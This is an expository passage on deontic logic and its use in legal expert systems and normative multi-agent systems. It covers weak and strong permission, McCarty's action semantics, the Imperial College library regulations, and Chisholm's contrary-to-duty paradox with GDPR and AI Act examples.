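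### Does "not forbidden" mean "permitted"?

Standard deontic logic (SDL) defines a permitted act as one that happens in some ideal world. The textbook *Logic 2* argues that every permitted act meets this condition, because an act that happens in no ideal world is incompatible with satisfying all the norms and so can't be permitted. The converse, that every act that happens in some ideal world is permitted, is more doubtful. An act can be compatible with all the norms merely because nobody has thought about it.

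The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin dealt with this by separating norms from statements about norms. A norm prescribes something, whereas a "norm-proposition" states that some authority has prescribed it. The same words can express either. A council that enacts "No camping in the park" forbids camping, but a visitor who says the same words to a friend only reports the council's rule, perhaps wrongly. Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, gives a version of their system with a possible-worlds semantics.

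Suppose the council's by-law forbids camping in the park, permits fishing from the east bank, and doesn't mention drones. Åqvist uses an operator N for "it follows from what the authority has ruled that" and an operator M for "it is compatible with what the authority has ruled that". With the council as the authority, this gives three kinds of report about an act A:

- A is obligatory according to the council: NO*A*.
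- The council strongly permits A: NP*A*.
- The council weakly permits A: MP*A*.

Fishing from the east bank is strongly permitted, because the council has ruled that people may do it. Flying a drone is only weakly permitted, meaning that the council has not forbidden it.

The difference matters when someone else makes a rule. If the council has authorised the park keeper to put up notices, the keeper can ban drones without contradicting the by-law, but a notice banning fishing from the east bank would contradict it, and an angler would have grounds to object. A program that records both activities as "not forbidden" would treat the two notices alike.

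In this system neither kind of permission implies the other. Weak permission implies strong permission only if the authority has settled the question, and the council has not settled the question of drones. Strong permission implies weak permission only if the authority's rulings are consistent. Åqvist does not require consistency, which is realistic, but if the by-law both requires and forbids the same thing, no possible world fits all the council's rulings. Every statement then follows from them, including that the council permits camping and that it forbids fishing, so one drafting mistake would make a whole encoded statute useless.

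Strong permission in this sense also does not solve the free choice problem. If the library's rules explicitly permit paying by cash or cheque, the program stores NP(*c* or *k*). This formula records that an authority granted the permission, but its P is still the P of SDL, so NP*k*, the explicit permission to pay by cheque, does not follow.

### McCarty's semantics of actions

*Permissions and Obligations* (McCarty, 1983) defines permission and obligation using a language for describing actions, instead of starting from ideal worlds. According to the abstract, this approach supports many plausible inferences and avoids the usual paradoxes.

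*A Language for Legal Discourse Is All You Need* (McCarty, 2022), a later summary, outlines the construction. The library's fine can serve as an example.

1. **States.** A state is a collection of facts. A partial state, or "substate", contains only some of them, such as the fact that Ada owes the library £5 and the fact that she has a £5 note. It leaves out the weather and everything else.
2. **Actions.** A simple action is a change from one partial state to another. When Ada pays by cash, she goes from owing £5 and having the note to owing nothing and not having it. A longer action is a sequence of partial states, which McCarty calls a "subworld".
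3. **Strict satisfaction.** A sequence strictly satisfies the description of an action if it contains what the description requires and nothing more. A sequence in which Ada pays by cash and also insults the librarian does not strictly satisfy "Ada pays by cash". A sequence strictly satisfies "α or β" if it strictly satisfies α or strictly satisfies β. The sequences that strictly satisfy a description are the ways of performing the action.
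4. **The permitted set.** A single set, the "Grand Permitted Set", contains all the ways of performing actions that are permitted. Everything outside it is not permitted.

McCarty then defines three operators, each of which can also have a condition, such as that the book is late:

- Pα: all the ways of performing α are permitted.
- Fα: none of the ways of performing α is permitted.
- Oα: only the ways of performing α are permitted.

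The definition of P produces free choice because it makes Pα true only if all ways of performing α are permitted. In SDL, by contrast, a permission needs just one ideal world.

Suppose that Ada could deal with her fine in three ways: pay by cash (*c*), pay by cheque (*k*) or tear up the bill (*t*). In one library the permitted set is {*c*}, and in another it is {*c*, *k*}. The ways of performing "pay by cash or cheque" are *c* and *k*.

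| Statement | Cash only: {*c*} | Cash and cheques: {*c*, *k*} |
|---|---|---|
| P(cash) | true | true |
| P(cheque) | false | true |
| P(cash or cheque) | false | true |
| O(cash) | true | false |
| O(cash or cheque) | true | true |

The column for the library that takes only cash shows that P(cash) can be true when P(cash or cheque) is false. In SDL, permission to do *p* always implies permission to do *p* or *q*, and this inference made the free choice axiom disastrous. McCarty's semantics blocks the inference, so it can include the axiom safely. If the library permits Ada to pay by cash or cheque, she may pay by cash and she may pay by cheque, but it does not follow that she may tear up the bill.

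The definitions seem to make the inference in Ross's paradox harmless rather than remove it. If only ways of paying by cash are permitted, then only ways of paying by cash or cheque are permitted. So if we read the definition of O literally, O(cash) still implies O(cash or cheque), as in SDL. But a permission no longer follows. In the cash-only library, O(cash or cheque) is true while P(cash or cheque) and P(cheque) are both false, so Ada cannot use the weaker duty to justify writing a cheque. Likewise, someone who must post a letter does not get permission to burn it.

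Step 3 must use strict satisfaction, which leaves out whatever else happens at the same time. Otherwise, the ways of paying by cash would include every possible future in which Ada pays by cash, even those in which she also steals the till. Since P requires all the ways to be permitted, the library could permit her to pay by cash only if it also permitted her to pay by cash and steal the till. The same problem would arise for other actions, so almost nothing would ever be permitted.

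A ban on smoking should also cover smoking while reading, so a model needs a further condition that combining a forbidden action with an innocent one doesn't make the forbidden one permitted. For obligations, the example leaves out actions unrelated to the fine, such as sneezing, because if they were listed, the word "only" would forbid Ada to do them.

McCarty keeps SDL's notion of permission as weak permission, written ¬Fα, which means that at least one way of performing α is permitted. In the cash-only library, paying by cash or cheque is weakly permitted because Ada may pay cash. McCarty calls Pα both "free choice" and "strong" permission. But Alchourrón and Bulygin use "strong" for permissions that an authority has granted, and a McCarty-style program would have to track those grants separately.

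### Meyer's alternative

In 1988 the Dutch computer scientist John-Jules Meyer published another logic of permitted and forbidden actions. It translates deontic logic into dynamic logic, which computer scientists had developed for reasoning about programs. In dynamic logic [α]*q* means that *q* is true after every way of performing α. Meyer added a statement V, meaning that the situation violates the law. This idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson. An action is forbidden if performing it always leads to a violation, so Fα means [α]V. It is permitted if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if not performing it is forbidden.

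The advantage of Meyer's approach is that it turns reasoning about duties into reasoning about what happens after an action, for which computer scientists already had methods. However, its definition of obligation requires a meaning for "not performing α". Meyer wanted Ada to count as not performing α if she does something else that has exactly the same effect, and this required a complicated definition. McCarty's language has no negated actions, so it defines obligation and prohibition separately.

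Meyer's logic also keeps the weak notion of permission, in which "permitted" means "not forbidden". In this logic, if you may post the letter, you may post it or burn it, but if you may pay by cash or cheque, it doesn't follow that you may pay by cheque. Van der Meyden tried to add free choice permission while keeping the methods of dynamic logic, and the main result is a complete set of axioms for the combination.

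### The Language for Legal Discourse

McCarty wanted to use the deontic operators inside a larger language for representing law, which he introduced in 1989 as the Language for Legal Discourse (LLD). LLD is a logic programming language like Prolog, but it can express more, such as rules whose conditions themselves contain rules. McCarty borrowed an example from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a container is sterile if every bug inside it is dead. A Horn clause cannot have a condition that begins with "every".

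The language also has categories of things. A typical formula is:

```
(Own ?o (Actor ?a) (Stock ?s))
```

Here an actor can be a person or a corporation, and stock is a kind of security. The program treats actors as things one counts and stock as something one measures, like water, so that it can represent the sale of part of a holding. The variable `?o` stands for the ownership itself, so other rules can refer to it. These features suit the problems that McCarty had met in TAXMAN. He later used the language for small projects, including one on *Eisner v. Macomber*, the 1920 Supreme Court case about whether a dividend paid in new shares is taxable income for the shareholder.

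In *Modalities Over Actions, I. Model Theory* (1994), McCarty gave the operators a new foundation. The action language now covered simultaneous and repeated events and had a proof procedure in the style of logic programming. McCarty also showed that deontic proofs become fairly simple in two restricted versions of the language.

One version has operators for obligation (O) and prohibition (F) but not permission (P). A program can then apply negation as failure to F, so that every action not explicitly forbidden is permitted. The other version has O and P but not F, and negation as failure makes every action not explicitly permitted forbidden. Citizens can usually rely on the first rule under the criminal law, while the second applies to a public body that may act only where the law authorises it. A program can't apply both rules to the same action, because an action the statute doesn't mention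 would then be both permitted and forbidden.

McCarty's approach handles silence in a statute better than SDL, whose definition of P settles the matter for every statute at once. The programmer has to decide which rule applies to whom, and a lawyer can check that decision. But the approach also makes McCarty's case for deontic logic less distinctive, because it relies partly on negation as failure, which plain Prolog also has.

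In 2022 McCarty wrote that his 1994 semantics worked technically but was "painfully complex", and he suggested replacing it. He maintained that the deontic part is very simple, and that the paradoxes come from the difficulty of describing actions and reasoning with defaults.

### Why working systems did without it

Herrestad found no legal expert system that used the logic Susskind and McCarty recommended, which is the most awkward fact for them. He judged that Susskind and Capper's Latent Damage system did not have "the slightest trace" of it. McCarty had specified his logic only on paper, and his aims were theoretical.

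The closest to an exception was ESPLEX, an Italian project that Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, places among the successors of the British Nationality Act program. ESPLEX had deontic operators, but its developers did little more than define "obligatory" and "permitted" in terms of each other. Herrestad thought this treatment so rudimentary that it hardly deserved to be called a deontic logic.

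Even a single definition from deontic logic can be useful. If "obligatory" means "not permitted not to", and keeping the book means not returning it, a program can detect the conflict between `must_return` and `may_keep`. The more elaborate parts of deontic logic are worth adding only if they do something that this definition cannot.

Herrestad attributes the gap to practical obstacles. There were no theorem provers for modal logic, and nobody had specified how to rewrite such a logic in a form that existing tools could run. Prolog can match a question O*q* with a stored O*q*, but it has no built-in way to derive O*q* from O*p* when *p* entails *q*. Developers therefore asked what they could do with the tools they had rather than how to represent the normative character of law.

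Users also showed little demand for deontic logic. The Dutch PROLEX project and several similar ones failed to win them over, while the Latent Damage system was relatively successful with a much simpler model. Herrestad concluded that users apparently cared less about an accurate model of legal reasoning than about other things. The evidence is weak, because the systems covered different areas of law and could have succeeded or failed for many reasons. But it does show that developers could leave out deontic logic and still find users.

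The lack of theorem provers can only be part of the explanation, because there were ways around it. As early as 1982, Marek Sergot sketched how to include obligations and permissions in an ordinary logic program, and Herrestad thought Prolog could readily have run it. Ronald Lee's *A Formal Description of Contractual Commitment* (1981) takes another approach, extending von Wright's logic with individual people and specific times to describe what the parties to a contract have committed themselves to do. Lee later developed DX, a prototype expert system for rules such as a university library's regulations. In *Reasoning About Actions and Obligations in First-Order Logic*, Lokhorst (1996) describes DX as an example of how to express theories about obligatory and permitted actions in ordinary predicate logic, and reports that some of these theories are easy to program in Prolog.

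Given DX, Herrestad's finding applies more to systems for solving legal problems, and to deontic logic in its modal form, than to every program that handles obligations. DX also supports his point that a program may have to handle obligations without needing a modal logic. However, DX was a prototype, so it is not evidence that users wanted such a program.

By 1996 theorem provers for modal logics existed, and Herrestad had the impression that those from MEDLAR, a European research project, were becoming more efficient every year. He still knew of no commercial product comparable to Prolog that included one. McCarty's language did not depend on such provers, at least after 1994, but he never wrote an interpreter for the whole language or used it to encode a complete statute. He explained in 2022 that nobody in those years was attempting anything as ambitious as "Rules as Code", a later movement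 to turn legislation into executable programs. He thought the project had since become feasible.

Herrestad still saw a use for deontic logic in building legal software. He distinguished three stages at which a developer might use a modal logic: an informal specification on paper, a formal specification against which the program can be verified, and the program itself. His survey of expert systems covered only the last. An informal specification needs no theorem prover, and a logic can still clarify the central concepts and help the developer keep the specification consistent. For example, a programmer who had worked through McCarty's definitions would know that a rule permitting payment by cash or cheque has to become two Prolog clauses, one for each method of payment.

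## The view that deontic logic is needed wherever rules can be broken

Marek Sergot argued in 1982 that legal expert systems could do without deontic logic, but about ten years later he helped make a case for it. *The Scientific Contribution of Marek Sergot* (Barker, Jones and colleagues, 2012) traces his work on the subject to his collaboration with Andrew Jones, a philosopher at the University of Oslo. Sergot still held that programs like the one for the British Nationality Act didn't need deontic logic, and Herrestad cites a 1993 paper by Jones and Sergot as a defence of that view. Jones and Sergot contributed a test for telling which programs do need it.

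On this view, a program needs deontic logic if it has to represent, and reason about, a difference between what ought to be the case and what is the case. Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, a later version of a 1992 article, call this the distinction between "the ideal and the actual". They argue that anyone who has to make the distinction explicit should take deontic logic seriously "in some form or other". In the notation of standard deontic logic (SDL), the program must be able to represent O*p* and ¬*p* together and draw conclusions from them.

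Jones and Sergot thought that researchers had failed to agree largely because they misunderstood what deontic logic is and paid too much attention to the wording of legislation. The criticism about wording applies most clearly to Susskind, who argued from the vocabulary of statutes. It also applies to Bench-Capon, whose argument from routine cases started from the word "must", and to anyone who points out that "shall be a British citizen" imposes no duty, because they are still studying the text rather than the program's task. It is less fair to McCarty, whose argument was about what shares and bonds are.

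### The library regulations at Imperial College

Jones and Sergot's main example was the borrowing rules of the library at Imperial College. These come to four short articles in the version that van Kralingen, Visser and colleagues (1999), in *A principled approach to developing legal knowledge systems*, reproduce:

- Article 1: the borrower "must" complete a separate form for each volume.
- Article 2: borrowers "should" return books by the date due.
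- Article 3: borrowers "must not" have more books on loan at any one time than their allowance, which is 6 for undergraduates, 10 for postgraduates and 20 for academic staff.
- Article 4: the library "will" issue no book to a borrower who has one overdue.

The verbs are a poor guide to what a program needs. The "should" in article 2 sounds like advice, but a borrower who keeps a book too long has broken a rule. Article 4 reads like a prediction, although a careless librarian could make it false. Article 3 is worded at least as firmly as any other article, yet software can largely enforce it.

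Some of the content is purely definitional. In the notation of the earlier library program, where X is a borrower and B a book:

```
allowance(X, 6)  if undergraduate(X).
allowance(X, 10) if postgraduate(X).
allowance(X, 20) if academic_staff(X).

has_overdue(X) if on_loan(X, B) and date_due(B, D)
               and today(T) and later(T, D).
```

The regulations set no loan period, so someone has to supply the due dates. Otherwise these clauses are like those for citizenship, since nobody can disobey the statement that an undergraduate's allowance is six.

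Articles 1, 3 and 4 all concern the moment when a book leaves the library, and a programmer can turn them into conditions for registering a loan:

```
register_loan(X, B) if form_completed(X, B)
                    and number_on_loan(X, N) and allowance(X, M)
                    and N < M and not has_overdue(X).
```

Suppose Ada, an undergraduate at Imperial, already has six books on loan, which is the limit. If she asks for a seventh, the computer will not register the loan. Jones and Sergot call this regimentation: the designer builds the system so that nobody can break the rule. Herrestad contrasts it with a program that might inform the librarian that Ada should not have another book, but leave the decision to the librarian. The regimented program does not need an operator meaning "must not", because it never has to deal with a loan registered in breach of the rule.

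However, regimentation at the desk does not cover everything in article 3. A lecturer with fifteen books who resigns and enrols as a postgraduate exceeds the new limit of ten, although every loan was in order. The librarian might also hand Ada the seventh book without registering it, and the computer's records would then not show the breach.

Article 2 is even harder to regiment. The computer can send Ada reminders, but it can't take the book out of her bag. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013), a chapter about systems of interacting software agents, uses a banking example to distinguish what a system can prevent from what it can only forbid. A bank can program its computers so that an account never goes below zero, because the balance exists inside the system. It cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance, so it can only forbid this and respond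 when it happens. Similarly, the library controls its loan records but not what borrowers do with the books.

So the library needs to record violations of article 2. This does not by itself show that deontic logic is necessary, because the clause for `has_overdue` already records them and article 4 uses the result as an ordinary condition. The definitional approach works as long as the library only wants to know whether to issue another book.

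It becomes less adequate when the library asks who broke which rule. Van Kralingen and colleagues designed a system that lists the rules broken in a given case and the people who broke them. They found that article 3 can contain two rules, one forbidding the borrower to exceed the allowance and another forbidding the librarian to issue a book to someone who has reached it. If Ada leaves with a seventh book, she breaks the first rule and the librarian breaks the second. The clause for `register_loan` mentions neither person's duty, so it can't support either conclusion.

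Van Kralingen and colleagues stored each rule with separate entries for the person it addresses, the conditions, the act, and whether the person "ought", "ought not", "may" or "can" do it. A predicate, `breached`, links people to the rules they have broken. This meets Jones and Sergot's test, because the system represents what someone ought to have done alongside what they did. But the formal version is written in a Prolog-like language with no modal logic, so the deontic logic that Jones and Sergot call for "in some form or other" can be quite simple.

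Researchers still use the library example. *Deontic Paradoxes in Library Lending Regulations* uses it to test Flint, a language for comparing interpretations of laws, and credits Sergot with introducing it as an argument for deontic concepts. *DPCL* (2022), which presents another language for writing norms, calls library regulation a classic example. In its version, a member has the power to borrow a book for up to a month. Borrowing creates a duty to return the book, and that duty includes a violation condition, which is met once the deadline has passed. The library also has the power to demand the book back early, and doing so creates a new duty for the borrower.

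### Hard and soft constraints

A library may not want to regiment a rule even where it can. Suppose Ada needs the seventh book for an examination the next morning and nobody else has asked for it. In a similar case that Herrestad takes from Jones and Sergot, the librarian finds the borrower's reasons good and would rather break the rule than let "that damned computer" prevent the loan. The computer imposes a hard constraint if it makes the loan impossible, and a soft constraint if it points out that the loan breaks article 3 but lets the librarian go ahead.

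A programmer who replaced a soft constraint with an exception for good reasons would change the rule's meaning. Van Kralingen and colleagues added a fifth article to the regulations, under which articles 3 and 4 do not apply if the Dean has given written permission. A librarian who lends Ada a seventh book with that permission has broken no rule, whereas one who lends it without permission, out of sympathy, has broken a rule, perhaps justifiably, and may have to explain why. If the program treated both loans as exceptions, the library could not find out how often its staff override the limit, or decide whether the limit is too low.

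The contrast also matters for ordinary databases. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum's 1996 report *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems* starts from the integrity constraints that designers use to keep false data out. For example, a person's age never decreases, so a personnel database that shows someone getting younger must contain an error, and the software can reasonably reject the entry.

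A rule that salaries never decrease looks similar but needs the opposite treatment. An employer can cut a salary in breach of the rule, and if the software rejects the new figure, the database will keep showing the old salary. The same goes for a rule that borrowers return books within three weeks. If the database rejects a four-week loan, it can't record Ada's loan accurately. Meyer and colleagues conclude that a system must be able to store violations of such rules and identify them as violations.

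They give a library example in a logic based on Meyer's earlier logic of actions. Slightly simplified, with *p* for a person and *b* for a book, it is:

```
[borrow(p, b)] O(return(p, b) within 3 weeks)
V_return(p, b) → O(pay(p, $2, b))
```

The first line means that after *p* borrows *b*, *p* must return it within three weeks. If *p* fails to, `V_return(p, b)` becomes true, and by the second line *p* must then pay $2. Meyer's earlier logic used a single statement V for every violation, whereas `V_return(p, b)` identifies the person, the book and the broken duty, so the system can attach the right penalty.

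Unlike the three-line program at the start, this version distinguishes a fine from a price for extra weeks. The duty to return the book does not depend on the penalty, so the library could abolish the $2 fine without making late returns acceptable. Paying the fine is also an obligation, which Ada can break too.

A Prolog programmer could reproduce much of this with a general rule that someone violates a duty if its deadline has passed and there is no record of the required act. So the example is a strong argument for storing duties separately from penalties, but a weaker one for using a modal logic to do it.

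Permissions give another reason not to treat every norm as a hard or soft constraint on data. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, point out that constraints seem able to represent obligations and prohibitions but not permissions, such as permission to use a computer file. A constraint marks some situations as unacceptable, but under this permission both using the file and leaving it alone are acceptable. Boella and colleagues therefore favour a general theory of norms, for example in deontic logic.

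### Agreement and disagreement with Bench-Capon

Herrestad reports that Jones and Sergot agreed with Bench-Capon that a program does not need deontic logic if the rules it represents cannot be broken. Examples are a pension calculation and a loan desk where the computer's decision is final. Jones and Sergot also accepted that some purposes require only a very rudimentary deontic logic.

They disagreed about how common the other situations are. Bench-Capon thought deontic reasoning became critical in hard cases. Jones and Sergot's test does not depend on how hard a case is. The late claimant who lives with a six-year-old presents a hard case in which nobody need have broken a duty, while Ada's overdue book is a routine case that does involve a broken duty.

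They also found violable rules inside computer systems. A specification may contain requirements for the system and further requirements that apply when it fails to meet them. A library might require its computer to record every loan at once, and require staff to write loans on paper when the computer is down. Designers of fault-tolerant software plan this way because hardware and programs fail. A specification that assumes the first requirement is always met cannot accommodate the second. Jones and Sergot's argument is most persuasive here, since no designer can make every breakdown impossible.

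In 1996 automatic programs were already collecting pages from the web, and badly behaved ones used so much computing capacity that they delayed other people's work. Herrestad adds that strict control over all of them might not be worth the resources it required. The alternative was to set standards, accept that some programs would violate them, and impose sanctions.

Later researchers treated the choice of how to get agents to comply with rules as a design problem. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre use game theory to distinguish methods that include regimentation and punishment. In *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, Bench-Capon observes that researchers on software agents often rely heavily on software that prevents violations, and he also discusses sanctions and rewards.

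### Law, computers and organisations as normative systems

Generalising from the examples of the library and the faulty computer, Jones and Sergot argued in their 1993 paper that law, computer systems and many kinds of organisation are all, at a suitable level of abstraction, "normative systems". By this they meant any set of interacting agents whose behaviour it is useful to regard as governed by norms. The agents can be people, groups, computers or a mixture, as in a library with borrowers, librarians and a loan computer.

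If the claim is right, a method for analysing duties in a statute should also work for a computer's security policy. Jones and Sergot (1992), in *Formal Specification of Security Requirements using the Theory of Normative Positions*, tried applying a theory of rights and duties from the analysis of law to rules about access to information. Computer security is a good test because its designers also have to distinguish what a user is able to do from what the user is permitted to do.

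Boella and colleagues object to the definition because a normative system does not contain the agents. This is partly a dispute about terminology, but it affects what a designer must describe, since a list of the library's rules does not include Ada or her habits. Meyer and Wieringa's definition raises a different problem. In the preface to a 1993 collection, they define normative systems as systems in whose behaviour norms play a role and which cannot be described or specified without normative concepts. This makes it trivially true that every normative system needs such concepts, so the substantive question is which systems qualify.

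Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, accepts the comparison between law and software but denies that deontic concepts are essential to it. The Code of Hammurabi, one of Logrippo's examples, consists almost entirely of rules that attach a consequence to an event. For example, anyone who steals an animal belonging to a god or the court shall pay thirtyfold. A rule that makes a router discard data from a particular source has the same form. Logrippo contrasts both with "Thou shalt not steal", which covers about a dozen of Hammurabi's articles but does not specify what happens to a thief. Logrippo conjectures that rules in Hammurabi's style can express every normative system, although the list of rules might be infinitely long.

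This is the definitional approach again, and it omits the norm that the rules are meant to implement. In another of Logrippo's examples, a hospital policy forbids the accounting department to see patients' health histories. A programmer can implement the policy by blocking the request, which is regimentation, or by allowing it and having the hospital penalise the employee, which leaves the policy breakable. Neither set of rules contains the policy, so an auditor who wants to know whether the rules carry it out needs a separate statement of it.

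Logrippo agrees with this much. He compares deontic statements to software requirements and event rules to the program that meets them, and he wants designers to keep the two separate. The remaining objection is practical, that modal logic adds complexity and many kinds of analysis don't need it.

### The Amsterdam workshop and its successors

By the early 1990s, researchers in several parts of computer science were working on rules that people or machines could break, and many of them had little contact with law. John-Jules Meyer, Roel Wieringa and Arend Soeteman of the Vrije Universiteit organised a workshop for them in Amsterdam from 11 to 13 December 1991, the first in the series now known as DEON. Jones and Sergot presented a paper on deontic logic and normative systems. Layman Allen, who had proposed his drafting method in 1957, and Charles Saxon presented a language for legal rules.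 Other speakers applied deontic logic to computer security, fault-tolerant programs, databases and contracts.

Most of the papers in the 1993 collection came from this workshop. In *Review of deontic logic in computer science*, an AI researcher reviewing the book reports being surprised to find common ground with a visiting colleague from distributed systems when they discussed it. This is only an anecdote, but one would expect such connections if Jones and Sergot's broader claim were right.

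Jones and Sergot edited the proceedings of the second workshop, held in Oslo in 1994. A third followed in Sesimbra, Portugal, in January 1996. In their report on it, *Third international workshop on deontic logic in computer science*, Brown and Carmo (1996) describe legal expert systems as among the earliest applications of deontic logic in computing and say that interest had since spread to other areas. They also restate Jones and Sergot's definition of a normative system, adding explicitly that actual behaviour may deviate from the ideal. Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues edited the proceedings of the sixteenth meeting in the series, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023).

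Brown and Carmo think computer science influenced deontic logic in turn. Dynamic logic, for example, gave logicians a new way to treat the old paradoxes. Computer scientists were also more willing to tolerate some of them. Meyer and colleagues argued that all the well-known paradoxes are harmless in practice, except those about what someone should do after breaking a duty. They reasoned that computer scientists want things that work well enough and don't have to solve every philosophical problem first.

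### Herrestad's verdict

Herrestad thought that whether legal expert systems need modal logic depends on the stage of development. He used three levels from his colleague Christen Krogh: informal specification, formal specification and running program. In an informal specification, a deontic logic can help the developer state the main requirements and the contingency plans without contradiction. For formal specification, Herrestad mentioned that Yoav Shoham at Stanford had used modal logic for autonomous agents, and that it was common in the analysis of cryptographic protocols. He did not feel competent to judge whether it suited verification better than other formal methods. In a running program, a deontic logic is useful if, for example, the program has to advise the librarian after someone has exceeded the allowance, or an autonomous program has to decide what to do after breaking a rule.

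Much of Jones and Sergot's case concerns specification, so it does not depend on finding a deontic logic inside a finished expert system.

Herrestad concludes that modal logic is desirable for legal expert systems but not necessary. He calls it a "dispensable tool" because a developer could build the same insights into a program by other means. He considers the objection that a developer who does this faithfully enough will have rebuilt the modal logic under another name. He grants that a program with exactly the same structure as an existing modal logic contains that logic, whatever language it is written in. But a program can use some of the insights without the whole structure. For example, the system by van Kralingen and colleagues, which came three years later, records who ought to have done what and who failed to do it, but has none of SDL's axioms.

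Simple methods may not be enough when a violation changes what people ought to do next. In Sergot's 1982 sketch of obligations in a logic program, as Herrestad reads it, a violated obligation disappears because its condition no longer applies. The program then cannot draw any conclusion about guilt or blame. Brown and Carmo likewise want a system to record that the original obligation existed and that someone violated it, even after a new obligation takes effect. Herrestad gives the example of a library that requires one kind of note in a book while the borrower is within the allowance and a different note once the borrower has exceeded it. To get the right instruction from those rules, a developer has to choose between factual and deontic detachment, and logicians had still not agreed how to choose.

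## Rules about broken duties, and the paradox they create

Many legal rules apply only after someone has broken another rule. Borrowers who return library books late must pay a fine. Under Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, providers who have reason to think that one of their high-risk AI systems violates the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Logicians call the duties that such rules impose contrary-to-duty obligations. A program that can't represent them is of little use for questions about fines, damages or recalls.

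In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about these obligations that standard deontic logic (SDL) has no good way of handling.

### Chisholm's four sentences

A man's neighbours need help. Three norms apply to him, and the last sentence reports what he does:

1. The man ought to go and help.
2. It ought to be the case that he tells them he is coming if he goes.
3. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
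4. He stays at home.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, an overview of deontic logic, point out that every plausible translation into SDL loses one of these two features. Let *g* mean that he goes and *t* that he tells them. The most literal translation leads to a contradiction:

1. O*g*
2. O(*g* → *t*)
3. ¬*g* → O¬*t*
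4. ¬*g*
5. O*g* → O*t*, from line 2 by axiom K.
6. O*t*, from lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. O¬*t*, from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
8. ¬O¬*t*, from line 6 by axiom D, because P*t* means ¬O¬*t*.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Deontic detachment produced the duty to tell the neighbours, and factual detachment produced the duty not to tell them. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could prove any duty and its opposite.

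The literal translation puts one "if" inside the obligation and the other outside. Putting both inside or both outside removes the contradiction but makes one of the norms redundant.

Suppose both conditionals go inside the obligation operator, so that the rule about not telling becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*). This already follows from O*g*. The man goes in every ideal world, so "if he does not go, he does not tell" is true in all of them because its condition is false. O(¬*g* → *t*) follows from O*g* in the same way. Every prohibition in a statute would likewise imply a rule that anyone who breaks it be fined £5, a rule that they be fined £5,000, and a rule that they not be fined.

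If both conditionals stand outside the operator O, the rule about telling becomes *g* → O*t*, which follows from the fact that he does not go. When he stays at home, every statement about what he must do if he goes is true, including that he must go barefoot if he goes.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, ran all four combinations through automated provers, with these results:

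| Rule if he goes | Rule if he does not go | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | contradiction |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | the rule for not going follows from O*g* |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | the rule for going follows from ¬*g* |
| *g* → O*t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | both rules are redundant |

### Legal versions of the puzzle

Herrestad moved the problem to a library. The librarian ought to put a green note in a normal loan, warning that the book is due in four weeks. When a borrower has exceeded the allowance, the librarian ought to leave out the green note and insert a red one, warning of a two-week limit. Suppose that Ada, whose allowance is six books, leaves with a seventh. Let *w* mean that her loans are within the allowance, *n* that the librarian inserts a green note and *r* that the librarian inserts a red one:

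1. O*w*
2. O(*w* → *n*)
3. ¬*w* → O(¬*n* ∧ *r*)
4. ¬*w*
5. O*n*, from lines 1 and 2 by axiom K.
6. O(¬*n* ∧ *r*), from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
7. O¬*n*, from line 6, because "no green note and a red one" entails "no green note".
8. ¬O¬*n*, from line 5 by axiom D.

The librarian needs the instruction in line 6, but SDL also yields line 5, and the two are incompatible.

A version of the paradox based on real legislation comes from work on LogiKEy, a framework for testing deontic logics and encoded norms by computer. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) explains that the user defines the deontic operators inside classical higher-order logic, a language for making statements about properties and relations as well as individuals. For example, O*p* becomes an abbreviation for "*p* is true at every world that the relation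 R marks as ideal". Existing theorem provers can then search for proofs, and Nitpick can search for counterexamples. Herrestad had blamed the absence of deontic logic from 1980s systems on a lack of provers, but that is no longer much of an obstacle.

*First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) uses the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an example:

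- A company must process personal data lawfully.
- If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them without delay.
- It must keep the data, for instance under an agreement with a customer, provided that it processes them lawfully.
- It has processed some of the data unlawfully.

The provers found these statements inconsistent in SDL. They also proved that the company must erase the data. That is the right answer, but the proof is worthless because any conclusion follows from inconsistent statements.

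The duties to process lawfully and to erase come from articles 5(1)(a) and 17(1)(d) of the GDPR, while the duty to keep the data comes from the agreement with the customer. Without the duty to keep the data, the remaining statements are consistent in SDL, provided that the "if" in the erasure rule stays outside the obligation. One ideal world in which the company processes data lawfully and also erases them is enough to make them all true. So the GDPR's own rules do not produce Chisholm's contradiction without an added duty to keep the data.

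The same is true of the AI Act. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, puts article 20 into Chisholm's form by adding that if a system complies, the provider "must not" take corrective action. The Act contains no such ban, and Lawniczak concedes in a footnote that "need not" might be a better reading. The paradox depends on "must not", because the duty to comply then leads to a duty not to correct the system, which conflicts with the duty to correct it. Reading it as "need not" creates no duty to leave the system alone.

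Lawniczak also found breach rules in the Act that do not fit Chisholm's pattern. The duty in article 20 depends on what the provider believes or has reason to believe, so it can apply to a system that actually complies. If an organisation that certifies AI systems stops meeting its requirements, article 36 places the duty to suspend or withdraw its status on a public authority.

However, James Forrester showed in 1984 with the "gentle murderer" that SDL can produce a contradiction even without an extra duty. Suppose Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her, so by factual detachment he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently entails killing her, and in SDL whatever a duty entails is also a duty, so he ought to kill her, which contradicts his duty not to.

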